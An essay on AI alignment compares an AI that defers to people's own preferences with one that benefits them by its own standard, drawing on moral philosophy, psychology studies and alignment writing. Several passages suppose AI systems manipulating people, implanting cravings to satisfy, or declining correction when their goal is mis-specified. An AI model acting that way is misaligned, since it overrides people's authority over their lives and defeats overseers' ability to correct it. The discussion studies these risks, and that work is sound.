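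A little algebra shows how easily two people can escape a similar loop, in which each cares about the other's satisfaction. His utility is U = c + a·V, as before. Let hers be V = d + b·U, where d is what she gets from her own consumption and b is how much she cares about him. Substituting one into the other gives

U = (c + a·d) / (1 − a·b)

If each cares half as much about the other's satisfaction as about their own consumption, a and b are both ½ and U has a definite value, 4c/3 + 2d/3. If a and b are both 1, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. Christiano has in mind only traces of kindness, for which a·b is so small that the loop hardly affects U.

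The commenter was more concerned with levels of reflection. The sister has wants, views about how her wants should change, and perhaps views about how those views should change. The commenter proposed caring about another person's views only up to the level at which one cares about others respecting one's own. That ends the regress, because people have views at only a few levels. The sister may want her brother to warn her about the brakes without nagging, but have no opinion on how persuasive he is allowed to be.

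Where she has no view, he has to decide, and a baby has no views on the subject. A very capable benefactor can do much more with this freedom than an ordinary brother can. Soares's chain of accepted steps depends on it, since hardly anyone has a view about a long series of changes that they would accept one at a time. The definition also doesn't specify which version of a person determines what is meant, the drunk one or the sober one, this year's or next year's. These look like the details that the commenter was ready to ignore, and they matter more as the benefactor gains power.

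### One addition to a social mind

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI alignment, has a hypothesis about how a goal like this could arise in a real mind. It begins with how people coordinate. When two people carry a table, they normally choose ends without speaking, so as to keep their combined walking distance short. If one is a despot and the other a servant, the despot takes the nearer end and the servant walks farther. In both cases, each person has to simulate the other. Sotala thinks people do this in almost every social situation, even in a grocery store, where they know how everyone would react if they took off their clothes and danced.

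The simulation produces a prediction of what the other person wants. In Sotala's last step, the mind values the other person getting it as an end in itself. He calls the resulting motive preference fulfillment and thinks it covers part of what people mean by love. For example, he didn't care about the ball-jointed dolls a friend of his collected, but he liked to think of her enjoying them. If she had lost interest, he would have wanted to know, so that he could please her better. A person who merely projected a love of dolls onto her would have kept buying them.

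On this hypothesis, any social mind already has nearly all the mechanisms that deferential kindness requires and needs only one more. Developers who train an AI to follow instructions would build most of these mechanisms in the process. Sotala accepts that evolution gave humans complicated rules about when to feel this kindness and when to feel envy or fear instead, but he sees no need for an AI to have those competing motives.

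Much depends on the addition. His servant predicts what the despot wants as carefully as any friend would, but does so to avoid punishment. One commenter, who was working on the same problem, thought this step was the hard part. The commenter pointed out that an advanced AI will also have a clear concept of not killing everyone, so one could just as well say that developers need only add a component that makes the AI value that. The commenter doubted that the source code would have a place to insert either goal, because an AI's model of other people emerges during training and isn't labeled.

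Sotala hoped that an AI trained to predict people and act in ways that please them would learn to value their satisfaction, because that is a natural way to do the job. Language had turned out to be easy in this way, since large enough models trained on enough text developed a surprisingly sophisticated grasp of it. A commenter replied that developers could find the right representation inside a network and still not know what to reward. As early as 2020, GPT-3 probably represented human preferences far better than toddlers do, yet Sotala thinks that even infants want to fulfill other people's desires. If so, wanting to fulfill them doesn't depend on understanding people well, and making AIs understand people better won't necessarily make them want to.

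The same commenter compared preference fulfillment with a goal much closer to benefiting people by one's own standards. Developers might locate an AI's concept of "human flourishing" and make the AI value whatever fits it. The commenter thought this method would work equally well, or equally badly, for preference fulfillment. Developers might also be able to instill preference fulfillment through the AI's empathetic simulations, which the commenter would trust somewhat more if anyone could work out how to use them. By this estimate, preference fulfillment is no harder to instill than the flourishing goal and may be a little easier, though nobody in the discussion knew how to instill either reliably.

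An AI may also model people differently from how humans do. *Niceness is unnatural*, the essay Sotala was disputing, argues against the hope that an AI without human tastes in art or humor might still cooperate with us because it cared. Sotala conceded one of its points, that people simulate each other largely by relying on their minds being similar. You can guess how a friend would take a broken promise by imagining how you would take it. An AI with a very different architecture may not be able to do this. Sotala replied that language models have such an architecture and at least sometimes simulate people decently. He added that some autistic people, who lack an automatic sense of what drives others, build explicit models and come to understand others better than people who never needed such models.

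His answer deals with prediction better than with caring. Perhaps imagining a friend's pleasure pleases us because we imagine it with the same mental machinery we use to feel our own. A mind that worked out the friend's pleasure from an explicit model would then predict it without enjoying it. But imagining yourself in your friend's place is also how you come to project your own preferences onto them, and a mind that studied everyone as a stranger might do this less.

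Even if the addition works, it may give the AI the wrong goal. Sotala worried that an AI might adopt the preferences of one person or a small group and ignore everyone else's. Another commenter worried that a powerful AI would satisfy people by changing what they want, or would stop their preferences from changing. A weak AI can do neither, so its behavior in training might not show which goal it had. Sotala agreed about the danger, and his idea of true niceness also includes respecting people's wish for their preferences to keep evolving. This makes the addition somewhat bigger than it first appeared.

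### Niceness without a maximum

A third commenter on Sotala's hypothesis compared an AI that cared about humans to people who love a cat but also care about the mice it enjoys frightening. They might give the cat artificial mice that feel nothing, though a cat that could reflect on this might feel deceived. The commenter expected the AI to make similar compromises, and probably larger and stranger ones.

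The same problem arises among people in Carlsmith's example of a sadist. Preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as much as possible, has to count the sadist's wish to hurt someone alongside the victim's wish to be left in peace.

Carlsmith distinguishes niceness from liking a particular arrangement of matter. An AI that wants only paperclips has a favorite arrangement, and so does a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with the best possible minds. Existing creatures are unlikely to fit either arrangement, so both agents have a reason to clear them away. In a case Carlsmith discusses, Yudkowsky asked Lex Fridman, a podcast host, to imagine escaping from aliens who practice something like factory farming. Yudkowsky granted that Lex was presumably nice and wouldn't slaughter them all on the way out. Lex eventually agreed that he would spare them, even though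 he could get away with killing them and their values differed from his. Carlsmith thinks people who discuss AI risk have come to regard more and more agents, humans included, as unfit to optimize the universe by their own values, so how one treats such agents matters a good deal.

An agent can also favor satisfied preferences as an arrangement, regardless of whose preferences they are. The brother could produce more satisfaction with his $1,200 if he replaced his sister with somebody who was delighted by anything. A preference utilitarian would have trouble explaining why this was wrong if the replacement was delighted enough. Carlsmith's direct responsiveness and Christiano's kindness toward existing weak agents both rule it out, because the sister is the person the brother is dealing with and she objects. So maximizing satisfied preferences can permit a replacement that deference forbids,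 even though the two goals look almost identical when written down and the first is, if anything, shorter.

It may help that niceness isn't naturally something to maximize. As one participant in the exchange with Habryka put it, "A nice person isn't being maximally nice, nor do they wish to be". An AI with that kind of kindness might never push the concept to the extremes at which Habryka expects it to fail. But a benefactor that responds to preferences without maximizing their satisfaction still has to decide how much weight to give the sadist's wish against the victim's. It can look for an answer the people involved would accept, but where they can't agree, it will have to use some standard of its own.

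## Does the contrast disappear if autonomy is part of wellbeing?

If a benefactor has to use some standard of its own, that standard could include people's freedom to run their own lives. A brother who thinks that choosing for herself is part of his sister's good has the same kind of reason to let her have the motorcycle as he had to recommend the savings account. Some philosophers' views of wellbeing suggest that respecting her preferences is then the same as benefiting her by his own standards. Whether it is depends on what wellbeing is and how autonomy relates to it.

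### What each theory asks of a benefactor

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups. Hedonists think a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

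A hedonist brother gives his sister whatever will please her most. That may well be the motorcycle, since people often know what they enjoy, and choosing can be enjoyable in itself. But as Darwall (2006) points out in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, a strict hedonist values autonomy only for the pleasure it brings. If the brother knew that his sister would enjoy sailing more than riding, even allowing for her annoyance at him, he would book the sailing lessons.

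An objective list gives him more grounds for overruling her. If the list includes knowledge but not autonomy, he may sign her up for Greek lessons she doesn't want, and her reluctance matters only because it will make her learn less.

Under a desire theory, the sister's good consists in getting what she wants. The own-standard brother's ranking of gifts for her, W, is then identical to her own ranking, V, and both brothers give eight riding days and four deposits. If her preferences changed, both gifts would change in the same way, so to tell the brothers apart we would have to change the benefactor's theory of her good. If the own-standard brother were persuaded by a defense of hedonism, he would start looking into sailing lessons, while the deferential brother would go on giving her what she wants, because his choice doesn't depend on a theory of her good.

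Even this agreement in action holds only for a desire theory that counts every desire. Darwall mentions environmentalists who work tirelessly for results that may not come until long after they are dead. He doubts that the results could benefit these people as much as they care about them. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about a person's own life. Suppose the sister would rather give the $1,200 to a wetland that will take two centuries to recover. The deferential brother sends the money to the wetland, while a brother who counts only her desires about her own life spends it on something nice for her.

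Desire theories also allow a benefactor to create desires in order to satisfy them. Derek Parfit imagined someone who gets you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure and does no harm, and then supplies it every morning for the rest of your life. You would have a strong desire satisfied every day, and a theory that only adds up satisfied desires implies that your life has improved. Most people would refuse if given the choice. A deferential benefactor would accept the refusal, because you now want to be left alone.

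Darwall suspects that preference-based theories became so popular during the last century because people liked the idea that they have a claim, something like a vote, to decide matters that concern them. He doubts that people changed their minds about what makes a life go well. If he is right, the desire theory agrees so closely with deference because respect for people's decisions was part of its appeal from the beginning.

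### Putting a weight on autonomy

Other philosophers make self-direction part of wellbeing without reducing wellbeing to getting what one wants. John Stuart Mill called a chapter of *On Liberty* "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being". Darwall reads him as holding that autonomy is part of a person's happiness as well as a means to it. For Mill, a plan of life gains value from being the person's own, even if somebody else could have drawn up a better one.

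Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* that people in modern societies can hardly flourish without autonomy, because these societies expect them to choose their own work, partners and homes. But he thought autonomy was valuable only when people used it to pursue something worthwhile, which leaves a benefactor to judge which pursuits are worthwhile. Raz still opposed most coercion, because a punishment such as prison reduces autonomy by restricting far more choices than the bad one it is meant to discourage. L. W. Sumner took wellbeing to be authentic happiness, meaning satisfaction with one's life that is informed and one's own. On his account, a benefactor can't make the sister better off by manipulating her into contentment.

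These views give an own-standard benefactor a strong reason to defer. How strong depends on how much autonomy is worth compared with everything else. Suppose the option the sister chooses brings her 5 units of other goods, such as pleasure and health, and the option her brother would impose brings her 10. Let w be the value to her of making the choice herself. Then

her choice is worth 5 + w

his choice for her is worth 10

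and he defers only if w is more than 5. If w is 6, her own choice wins by 11 to 10.

Suppose a much more capable benefactor can find an option worth 100. With w still at 6, imposing it scores 100 and deferring scores 11, so the benefactor overrides her. It would defer only if w were more than 95. Nothing about the sister has changed, including how much her autonomy matters to her life, but she has lost her say because the benefactor can do more for her. Any finite weight on autonomy can be outweighed if the imposed option is good enough.

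The benefactor would do better still to offer her the option worth 100 and let her accept it, since she would then have 100 + w. Imposing it makes sense only if she refuses. An own-standard benefactor that values autonomy therefore has a reason to try persuasion first, and most benefactors capable of finding the better option will probably be good at persuasion too. How much this protects her depends on what counts as her own choice. The benefactor has to rely on honest argument if a choice counts only when nobody has manipulated her into it, as Sumner's account suggests, but it can use manipulation if any agreement counts.

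Autonomy could also be a condition on other goods instead of an extra good. Suppose that goods imposed on someone are worth only a fraction q of what they would be worth if she had chosen them. Setting w aside, the first benefactor defers if 10q is less than 5, which means q is below one half. The second defers only if q is below one twentieth. If q were zero, no imposed good could benefit her, however large the offer, but that is hard to believe of every good, since someone vaccinated against her will is still protected from measles.

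The remaining possibility is that the benefactor compares options by autonomy first and considers other goods only to break ties.

| How autonomy counts | Imposed option worth 10 | Imposed option worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| It adds w to a chosen option | Defers if w is above 5 | Defers if w is above 95 |
| An imposed good keeps only a fraction q of its value | Defers if q is below 1/2 | Defers if q is below 1/20 |
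| It has absolute priority | Defers | Defers |

Giving autonomy absolute priority stops the brother from trading his sister's autonomy for other goods, but it has a serious drawback. If she has said she wants no vitamins, he can't slip her one even if it would spare her ten years of pain. Her health and happiness count only when his options are tied on autonomy, and ties will be rare because almost everything he does affects how much control she has over her life.

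Putting his sister's autonomy before everything else doesn't make a brother deferential either. Suppose she wants to enter a convent and take a vow of obedience. A deferential brother would drive her there, but one who puts her autonomy first has a reason to stop her, because she will have less of it once she has taken the vow. In a smaller and more common case, she is tired of deciding things and wants him to pick the restaurant, but a brother intent on her autonomy will keep asking her to choose.

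Somebody also has to set w. If the brother sets it by his own idea of how much self-direction is worth, he may give her more or less of it than she wants. If he asks her and uses her answer, he has begun to defer to her.

### Whose decision it is

Suppose the brother gives autonomy enough weight that he never overrides his sister. According to Darwall, there may still be something wrong with how he treats her.

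Darwall compares a small child who protests against eating something healthy with a middle-aged daughter who is back at her parents' house. The child's parents can be guided by her welfare and need not give her protest much weight in itself. The daughter's parents know that making her own decisions is an important part of her wellbeing, but so is her diet. They weigh the two and conclude that she will be better off if they badger her into eating her broccoli. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be mistaken, but his main objection is that they ignored her authority as an adult to demand, within limits, that others let her make her own choices. They did so as soon as they treated the matter as a calculation about her good. He calls this "autonomy as demand" and contrasts it with autonomy as a benefit.

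In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) makes the difference sharper with two hospital patients. Bob has had a stroke and will die of malnutrition unless he has surgery to insert a feeding tube. He understands this but refuses because he doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk. Carl needs the same operation and also refuses, but he is confused about where he is, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and has never been competent to make such decisions, so somebody else has to decide for him.

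Carl's surrogate may still reasonably decide against the operation because Carl is so set against it. Forcing it on him might do him more harm than good, and getting his own way may be part of what is good for him. In Groll's terms, Carl's will is then "substantially decisive", the weightiest consideration in judging what is good for him. Bob's will should be "structurally decisive", meaning that, like an order from someone entitled to give it, it makes what would be good for Bob irrelevant to whether the doctor may operate.

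In another version of the case, Bob's doctor treats him as the surrogate treats Carl. She counts his wish as part of his good, finds that it tips the balance against surgery, and tells him she has decided not to operate because he doesn't want it. Bob objects that the decision was never hers to make. She has done what he wants because he wants it, but Groll thinks she has failed to respect his will. Informed consent, the rule that doctors may not treat competent patients without their permission, also gives the decision to Bob.

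Bob's complaint is about more than the doctor's manner, because her way of deciding would lead to different actions if the facts changed. If a new technique made the surgery twice as beneficial, she would have to weigh the benefit against his autonomy again, and she might overrule him. A doctor who accepted his authority would tell him about the new technique and ask him again. So a benefactor who counts autonomy as one good among others can behave exactly like a respectful one for years, until another good outweighs autonomy.

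Groll thinks that running his own life is part of Bob's good, but that Bob's authority gives the doctor a further reason to obey him, which doesn't depend on how much good obeying him does. He contrasts this with authority about facts. An expert's claim gives you no reason to believe it if you know it is false, but you can have reason to comply with a demand even when you know that complying will do no good, because the person making it is entitled to.

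Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong also object to paternalism for reasons other than the harm it does, though they describe the problem differently. Shiffrin, as Groll quotes her, thinks a paternalist need not be concerned with the other person's welfare. He may act simply because he thinks he knows better, or could do better, in a matter over which the other person has authority. On this view, a brother who secretly rewrites his sister's letter to their aunt because he thinks he has a better style is being paternalistic, even if he cares only about the prose.

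On Quong's definition of paternalism, as described by Moles (2015) in *Nudging for Liberals*, a paternalist tries to improve someone's welfare in a particular situation because of a negative judgment about that person's ability to handle it well. Quong objects that this fails to treat people as free and equal, since it denies that they have the capacity to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Moles notes that Quong can accept all the evidence that people choose badly. His objection concerns the status people should grant one another, and someone who manages money badly can still have that status.

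The sister's authority doesn't extend to her brother's $1,200, so she can't order him to spend it on riding days. She can refuse the vouchers, though, and Groll suggests that gift-givers normally rely on a tacit permission, which a friend withdraws by hating or resenting what they give. Her authority explains why her brother may not lock up a motorcycle she has bought, but it doesn't explain why he should help her buy one, which depends on his wanting her to have what she wants.

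Someone can also be deferentially kind to a person without respecting her authority. In the formula for deferential kindness, U = c + a·V, her wishes are one term in a sum, and if a is small enough, he would sell her motorcycle and keep the money. Respect for her authority rules this out however little he likes her. The trace of kindness that Christiano hopes for therefore protects people less than respect for their authority would.

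Authority may not explain every objection to paternalism either. Groll describes Eleanor, who owns a large company and bans trans fats from its cafeteria purely for her employees' good, even though all of them had opposed the ban in a survey. Many people would think she was wrong to do this, but few would object if she had done it to cut her health-care costs. Yet the employees probably don't have the authority to dictate the menu. Groll takes cases like this as a reason to look for a further explanation of what is wrong with paternalism.

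Defenders of Mill can answer that authority itself rests on wellbeing. Perhaps people do best where nobody may overrule their decisions about their own lives, so a benefactor who cares about their good should adopt that as a rule instead of calculating case by case. Groll lists Mill and Raz among the philosophers who explain authority in terms of some good, and Darwall among those who reject the idea. Explaining authority this way is probably the most promising way to reconcile the two kinds of kindness, and it works well while breaking the rule usually does harm. But a benefactor might be sure that breaking it once, in secret, would do enormous good. If the benefactor breaks it then, they were following it only as a guide to people's good. If they keep it, they are treating people's decisions as binding even when overruling them would be better for those people, which is what Darwall thinks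 a benefactor should have done all along.

### Promoting autonomy and honoring it

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two ways of responding to a value. Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, by whatever means work. Honoring it means acting in accordance with it oneself, even if that leads to less of it overall. Someone who promotes honesty might tell a lie to prevent ten other lies, but someone who honors honesty would not.

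Darwall applies a distinction of this kind to autonomy. Suppose that if you interfere with one person's choice, somebody else will be shocked into not interfering with another person's choice in the same way. One interference will happen whatever you do, so if autonomy is only a valuable outcome, the number of interferences gives you no reason to leave the first person alone. But if that person has a claim against you, you should not interfere, even to prevent the other interference. The view that autonomy is only an outcome to promote is more worrying if your interference would prevent two others, because it then gives you a reason to interfere.

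Restricting a person's autonomy now can also give the same person more of it later. Suppose the sister will make ten important decisions a year for the next forty years, and that riding a motorcycle gives her a 2% chance of dying almost at once. If each decision counts equally, riding would deprive her of eight decisions on average (2% of 400), and forbidding it would deprive her of one. A brother who wants her to make as many decisions as possible would therefore take away her keys, even if he valued her safety only as a means to more decisions.

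This makes absolute priority less safe than it appears. A promoter who follows the rule in the table's last row will not override a choice for 100 units of other goods, but will override it for a little more autonomy later. The promoter would have to stop her from doing anything that might shorten her life or narrow her options, such as climbing mountains or having four children. To defer reliably, a benefactor would have to honor her choices, not just place a high value on how many she makes.

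Honoring people's choices can mean just leaving them alone, which sometimes harms them. A sensible benefactor will presumably also give them more control over their lives when it can do so without overriding their choices.

Moles argues that governments may use nudges to help people secure their autonomy. He says this need not be disrespectful, because it doesn't involve judging some people less able than others to pursue their plans. By a nudge he means a deliberate feature of how someone arranges choices, one that would not affect a perfectly rational person and that anyone can easily resist. For example, employers who enroll workers in a pension plan automatically, with the right to opt out, greatly increase enrollment. The argument depends heavily on people being able to resist easily. An opt-out form meets this condition, but a benefactor who knew exactly which arrangement would work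 on each person could keep every option formally open while leaving little doubt about the result.

### Do people with more autonomy fare better?

Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence on whether autonomy and wellbeing go together. Much of it comes from research on self-determination theory, which holds that all people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and close relationships, and that they do well when they meet these needs. Critics reply that autonomy is a Western value that matters less in collectivist societies.

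Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2017), in *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, with 12,906 participants. Participants rated statements such as "My choices are based on my true interests and values" and reported how they felt or how satisfied they were with their lives. The average correlation between autonomy and wellbeing was 0.46, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.48 in the American samples and 0.43 in the East Asian ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but the analysis had only a 41% chance of detecting a small difference, so the result is mainly evidence against a large one.

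The samples' results varied a lot around the average. About 89% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance, and country did not explain it. Autonomy was also more closely related to satisfaction with life (0.49) than to pleasant feelings (0.39). A hedonist would care more about the figure for pleasant feelings. The gap may not be real, though, since the margins of error overlap and only seven samples contributed to the figure for life satisfaction.

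Several explanations could account for a correlation of this size. Autonomy may make people happier, or happy people may feel freer. Having money could produce both, and a habit of giving cheerful answers could raise both scores, since every study relied on self-reports. Yu and colleagues therefore call for longitudinal and experimental studies to find out what causes what.

Even proof that autonomy makes people happier would not settle whether it is part of wellbeing. A hedonist would take the proof to show that autonomy is a good means to pleasure. Mill's view could be true even if autonomy and happiness were uncorrelated, since a life might go better because it is one's own without feeling any better. To correlate autonomy with happiness, the researchers had to measure them separately, so their results can't show whether both belong on a list of the things that make up a good life.

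The studies also measured something different from what a deferential benefactor protects. Self-determination theorists define autonomy as a sense of acting willingly and in line with one's values, which they distinguish from independence. A woman who gladly lets her family choose her career can have plenty of autonomy in this sense. So can a woman who doesn't notice that a skillful benefactor has steered her, because she will feel that the choice was hers. A benefactor trying to maximize autonomy as these questionnaires measure it would only need to produce that feeling.

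The correlation also doesn't determine how large w should be. Even if all of it were due to autonomy making people happier, lowering someone's sense of autonomy by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ, would lower her wellbeing by about 0.46 of a standard deviation. A benefactor who could raise her wellbeing by more than that in some other way would still leave her better off by overriding her. The harm from being overruled may be greater than this estimate, because actively frustrating someone's need for autonomy may do more damage than merely failing to satisfy it, and Yu and colleagues did not have enough studies to separate the two. But if the harm is greater, the benefactor would only need a larger gain elsewhere before overriding her.

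## Is it simpler to point at someone's values or to write down a standard?

Even a benefactor who values autonomy highly has a different goal from one who defers, so we can ask which goal is shorter to state. A fair comparison has to allow for what the benefactor already knows. "Whatever she wants" looks shorter than a list of everything that is good for a person only because English speakers already know what a person is and what wanting is.

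### Counting the bits

Suppose the own-standard brother judges his sister's life by twenty goods, such as health, sleep and savings, and gives each a weight. If each weight takes ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 weights, his standard takes 200 bits. The deferential brother's goal instead points to his sister's values. Singling her out from the roughly eight billion people alive takes 33 bits. Assume it takes another 30 bits to specify what counts as her values (what she asks for now, what she would ask for after a week's thought, and so on) and 30 more to specify what counts as serving them. The pointer then takes 93 bits, less than half as many as the standard.

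All of these figures except the 33 are illustrative, and others could easily reverse the result. If a brother cared only about his sister's health, his standard would take just a few bits. The twenty weights may also depend on one another. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, considers an AI that has to predict most of a person's values from the few that show in behavior, and argues that human values have a generative structure. If five basic weights and some general rules determined the other fifteen weights, the standard would shrink to 50 bits plus the rules.

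The pointer does better when there are more people to help. The brother's list needs another 200 bits to suit a second person with different tastes. A pointer to "whoever I am dealing with" covers everybody and doesn't need the 33 bits, but it needs a rule for when people's wants conflict.

The benefactor's existing knowledge matters more than any of this. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about people needs 1,000 bits to define each of the twenty goods and 50,000 bits to define what it means for a creature to want something.

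| What the agent already knows | Twenty-weight standard | Pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about people | 20,200 bits | 50,093 bits |
| What health, sleep and savings are, but not how minds work | 200 bits | 50,093 bits |
| What the goods are and how people's minds work | 200 bits | 93 bits |

So the pointer is the shorter goal only if the agent understands minds. An AI that has learned from a vast amount of human writing is presumably close to the last row. But such an AI can also state a standard of its own briefly. If it has a million concepts, it can name any of them in 20 bits. "Human flourishing" is probably one of them, and the goal of producing whatever fits that concept would be shorter than a pointer to one woman's values.

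Having a concept is also different from having a goal that uses it. The million concepts may include "what she wants", but they would also include "what she is afraid of" and "what she could be talked into paying". A good model of people makes every goal about people shorter to describe, including the goal of exploiting them, so it gives deference no special advantage over manipulation.

An agent that knew the sister very well could also copy her values into a standard of its own. The copy takes few extra bits to state because the agent already knows her values. It leads to the same gifts as the pointer until she changes her mind. If she later comes to prefer saving, a benefactor with the copy will keep giving her eight riding days.

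### A limit on the difficulty

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a pointer can save a great deal of work. In a footnote to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that giving an AI all of humanity's preferences is at most as hard as getting it to adopt an indirect goal that points at humanity and at what humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more. Installing the pointer is enough, however many preferences people have. Nobody has to predict how people's values will improve, because the pointer can follow the changes.

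Yudkowsky and Soares still think the task is hard. The pointer removes only the difficulty caused by the number of human preferences and the trade-offs among them. Someone still has to make sure that the AI has the right idea of who counts as human and what they want, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect both ideas to depend on many value-laden concepts. They consider today's training methods too coarse for this, especially if developers are racing one another. They also doubt that such a goal would survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself.

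Most of these reasons apply to any goal developers might choose. If training is too coarse to install a pointer, it is probably too coarse to install twenty particular weights. So the reasons are evidence that it is hard to give an AI a chosen goal, but they don't show that deference is harder to install than a chosen standard.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters even more that the AI let people correct it when they discover a mistake, even if this would greatly change what it does. They expect this willingness to be hard to maintain as the AI becomes more capable, because it works against the AI's ability to steer toward its goals. A correct pointer would seem to help, since people who are trying to fix an AI clearly want it fixed. But the AI that most needs correcting is one whose pointer is wrong, and it might not count people's wish to fix it among the wishes it serves.

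### Telling her wants from her mistakes

Suppose the sister buys the motorcycle and regrets it a month later. She may have wanted it and then changed her mind, or she may never have wanted it and made a mistake. The pointer's 30 bits for "what counts as her values" have to settle questions like this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot settle them. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

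They divide a person into two parts. A reward function scores what she might do in each situation, and a planner, which contains all her good sense and biases, turns those scores into behavior. They then assume that an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Even with this knowledge, the observer still has to decide how much of her behavior to attribute to her values and how much to her planner.

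For example, suppose the sister takes a riding day over a deposit whenever she has the choice.

| Score for riding | Score for a deposit | How she chooses | What a benefactor would give her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest score | Riding days |
| −1 | 1 | Takes the option with the lowest score | Deposits |
| 0 | 0 | Takes riding, whatever the scores | Anything, since she values nothing |

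All three rows predict her behavior perfectly. Only a few changes of sign separate the sensible explanation from its opposite, so the two are about equally simple. The explanation that she values nothing may be simpler than either, because it has no values to record.

Opposite explanations of the same action can both sound reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and is relying on the favorable odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the tens, and call to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. We could normally find out which one she has by watching her play when she knew his cards, but only because we already assume a lot about how people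 pursue what they want.

One critic objected that this argument would also rule out physics. Any record of events fits the "law" that exactly those events happen, yet physicists still find better laws. Perhaps the true account of a person's wants and errors is also the shortest account of her behavior, since those wants and errors produced it. This is a good reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the true account must be longer than the silly ones. But it doesn't address the changes of sign, which leave the length almost the same.

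Assuming that people usually choose what they want would rule out the opposite explanation, and this might take only a bit or two. So a pointer could still be short, even though the result proves that some of its bits can't come from watching the person, however closely or for however long. Armstrong and Mindermann call what these bits contain "normative assumptions", and think people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

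The finer assumptions could take many more bits. In one experiment, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A benefactor who wanted to know what a box of chocolates was worth to someone would have to decide how much of that person's price was a mistake. An own-standard benefactor can skip this question if the standard is something like health. Deference therefore requires extra complexity to separate wants from errors.

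Armstrong and Mindermann also explain, in an appendix, how a small doubt about someone's values could lead an AI to change them. Suppose an AI could give the sister a craving for the sound of a bell, which it could then satisfy perfectly. It is 99% sure that her old values are the real ones, and by those her life scores 0.5 with or without the bell. It allows a 1% chance that whatever she wants after the change is what really counts, in which case her life would score 1. Leaving her alone then has an expected score of 0.5, while giving her the craving has

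0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505

so the AI gives her the craving. It would have a much larger incentive to take over her decisions if she was bad at getting what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination. The bits for "what counts as serving her values" would have to supply both.

### What her wants are about

Even if the brother knows what his sister wants, he may not know what in the real world would satisfy that desire. Suppose she wants her grandmother's ghost to be happy, and he doesn't believe in ghosts. He could tend the grave, tell her the ghost is doing well, or try to convince her there isn't one. None of these gives her what she wants, which is for a real ghost to be happy.

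In *The Pointers Problem*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, such as trees, cars, other people's feelings or, in one of his examples, the happiness of ghosts. He calls these latent variables, meaning things that a mind infers instead of observing directly. People want these things to go well whether or not they ever find out. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if no evidence about the friend ever reaches them.

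An AI therefore can't learn people's values just by asking them to rate what they see. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of those worlds, there is a genocide in an obscure country. Few of the pictures show it, so the person usually doesn't notice and gives a low rank only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news. The AI concludes that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead would help only if they could predict what the actions would do. Some actions might not fit into their understanding of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval person's.

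So the AI has to plan with either the person's picture of the world, including its factual errors, or its own, which may leave out some of what the person cares about.

This isn't a serious problem for most everyday wants. Wentworth thinks even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognize trees, because they form a repeating pattern that is useful for prediction. The same is surely true of motorcycles. The problem is worse for wants that involve souls, honor or the dignity of the dead, which matter a great deal to many people.

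An AI that benefits people by its own standard doesn't need the translation, because that standard already concerns things in its own picture of the world. But developers who wanted an AI to promote health would have to locate health in the AI's picture, and do the same for each of the other nineteen goods. Only an AI that acquired its standard without anyone choosing it would avoid this problem. Own-standard benevolence is therefore easier to arrive at by accident, but developers wouldn't find any particular standard easier to install.

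### Humans who serve ants

Two worldviews could differ much more than a believer's and a skeptic's do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants would want "by the ants' own concepts". He writes seven short memoirs by such humans, each serving ants in a different way, and finds none of the arrangements completely satisfactory.

In the earliest memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they don't know what to do when the ants start dying of a disease. Another group can make its own plans, and it covers much of the land with anteater farms because its members find killing anteaters near a colony so satisfying. A more cautious group takes only actions that ants could recognize. It leads infected ants away from the colony but is not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

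These cases are less of a problem for deference than they seem. The anteater farmers want the satisfaction of killing anteaters, which isn't the same as wanting the ants to get what they want. The cautious humans could develop the drug if they only had to share the ants' ends and could choose their own means. A woman who wants a safe motorcycle doesn't need to understand the chemistry of brake fluid. But the restriction on means is there to prevent surprises like the farms. Without it, a benefactor has to have exactly the right end.

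In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything that leaves the ant hills as they are. They fill Mars with laboratories and plan to move the Earth when the sun begins to fail. The ants are safe, but they can never live on other planets, even if they would be glad to, because that would mean changing the ant hills. Some people might settle for an arrangement like this.

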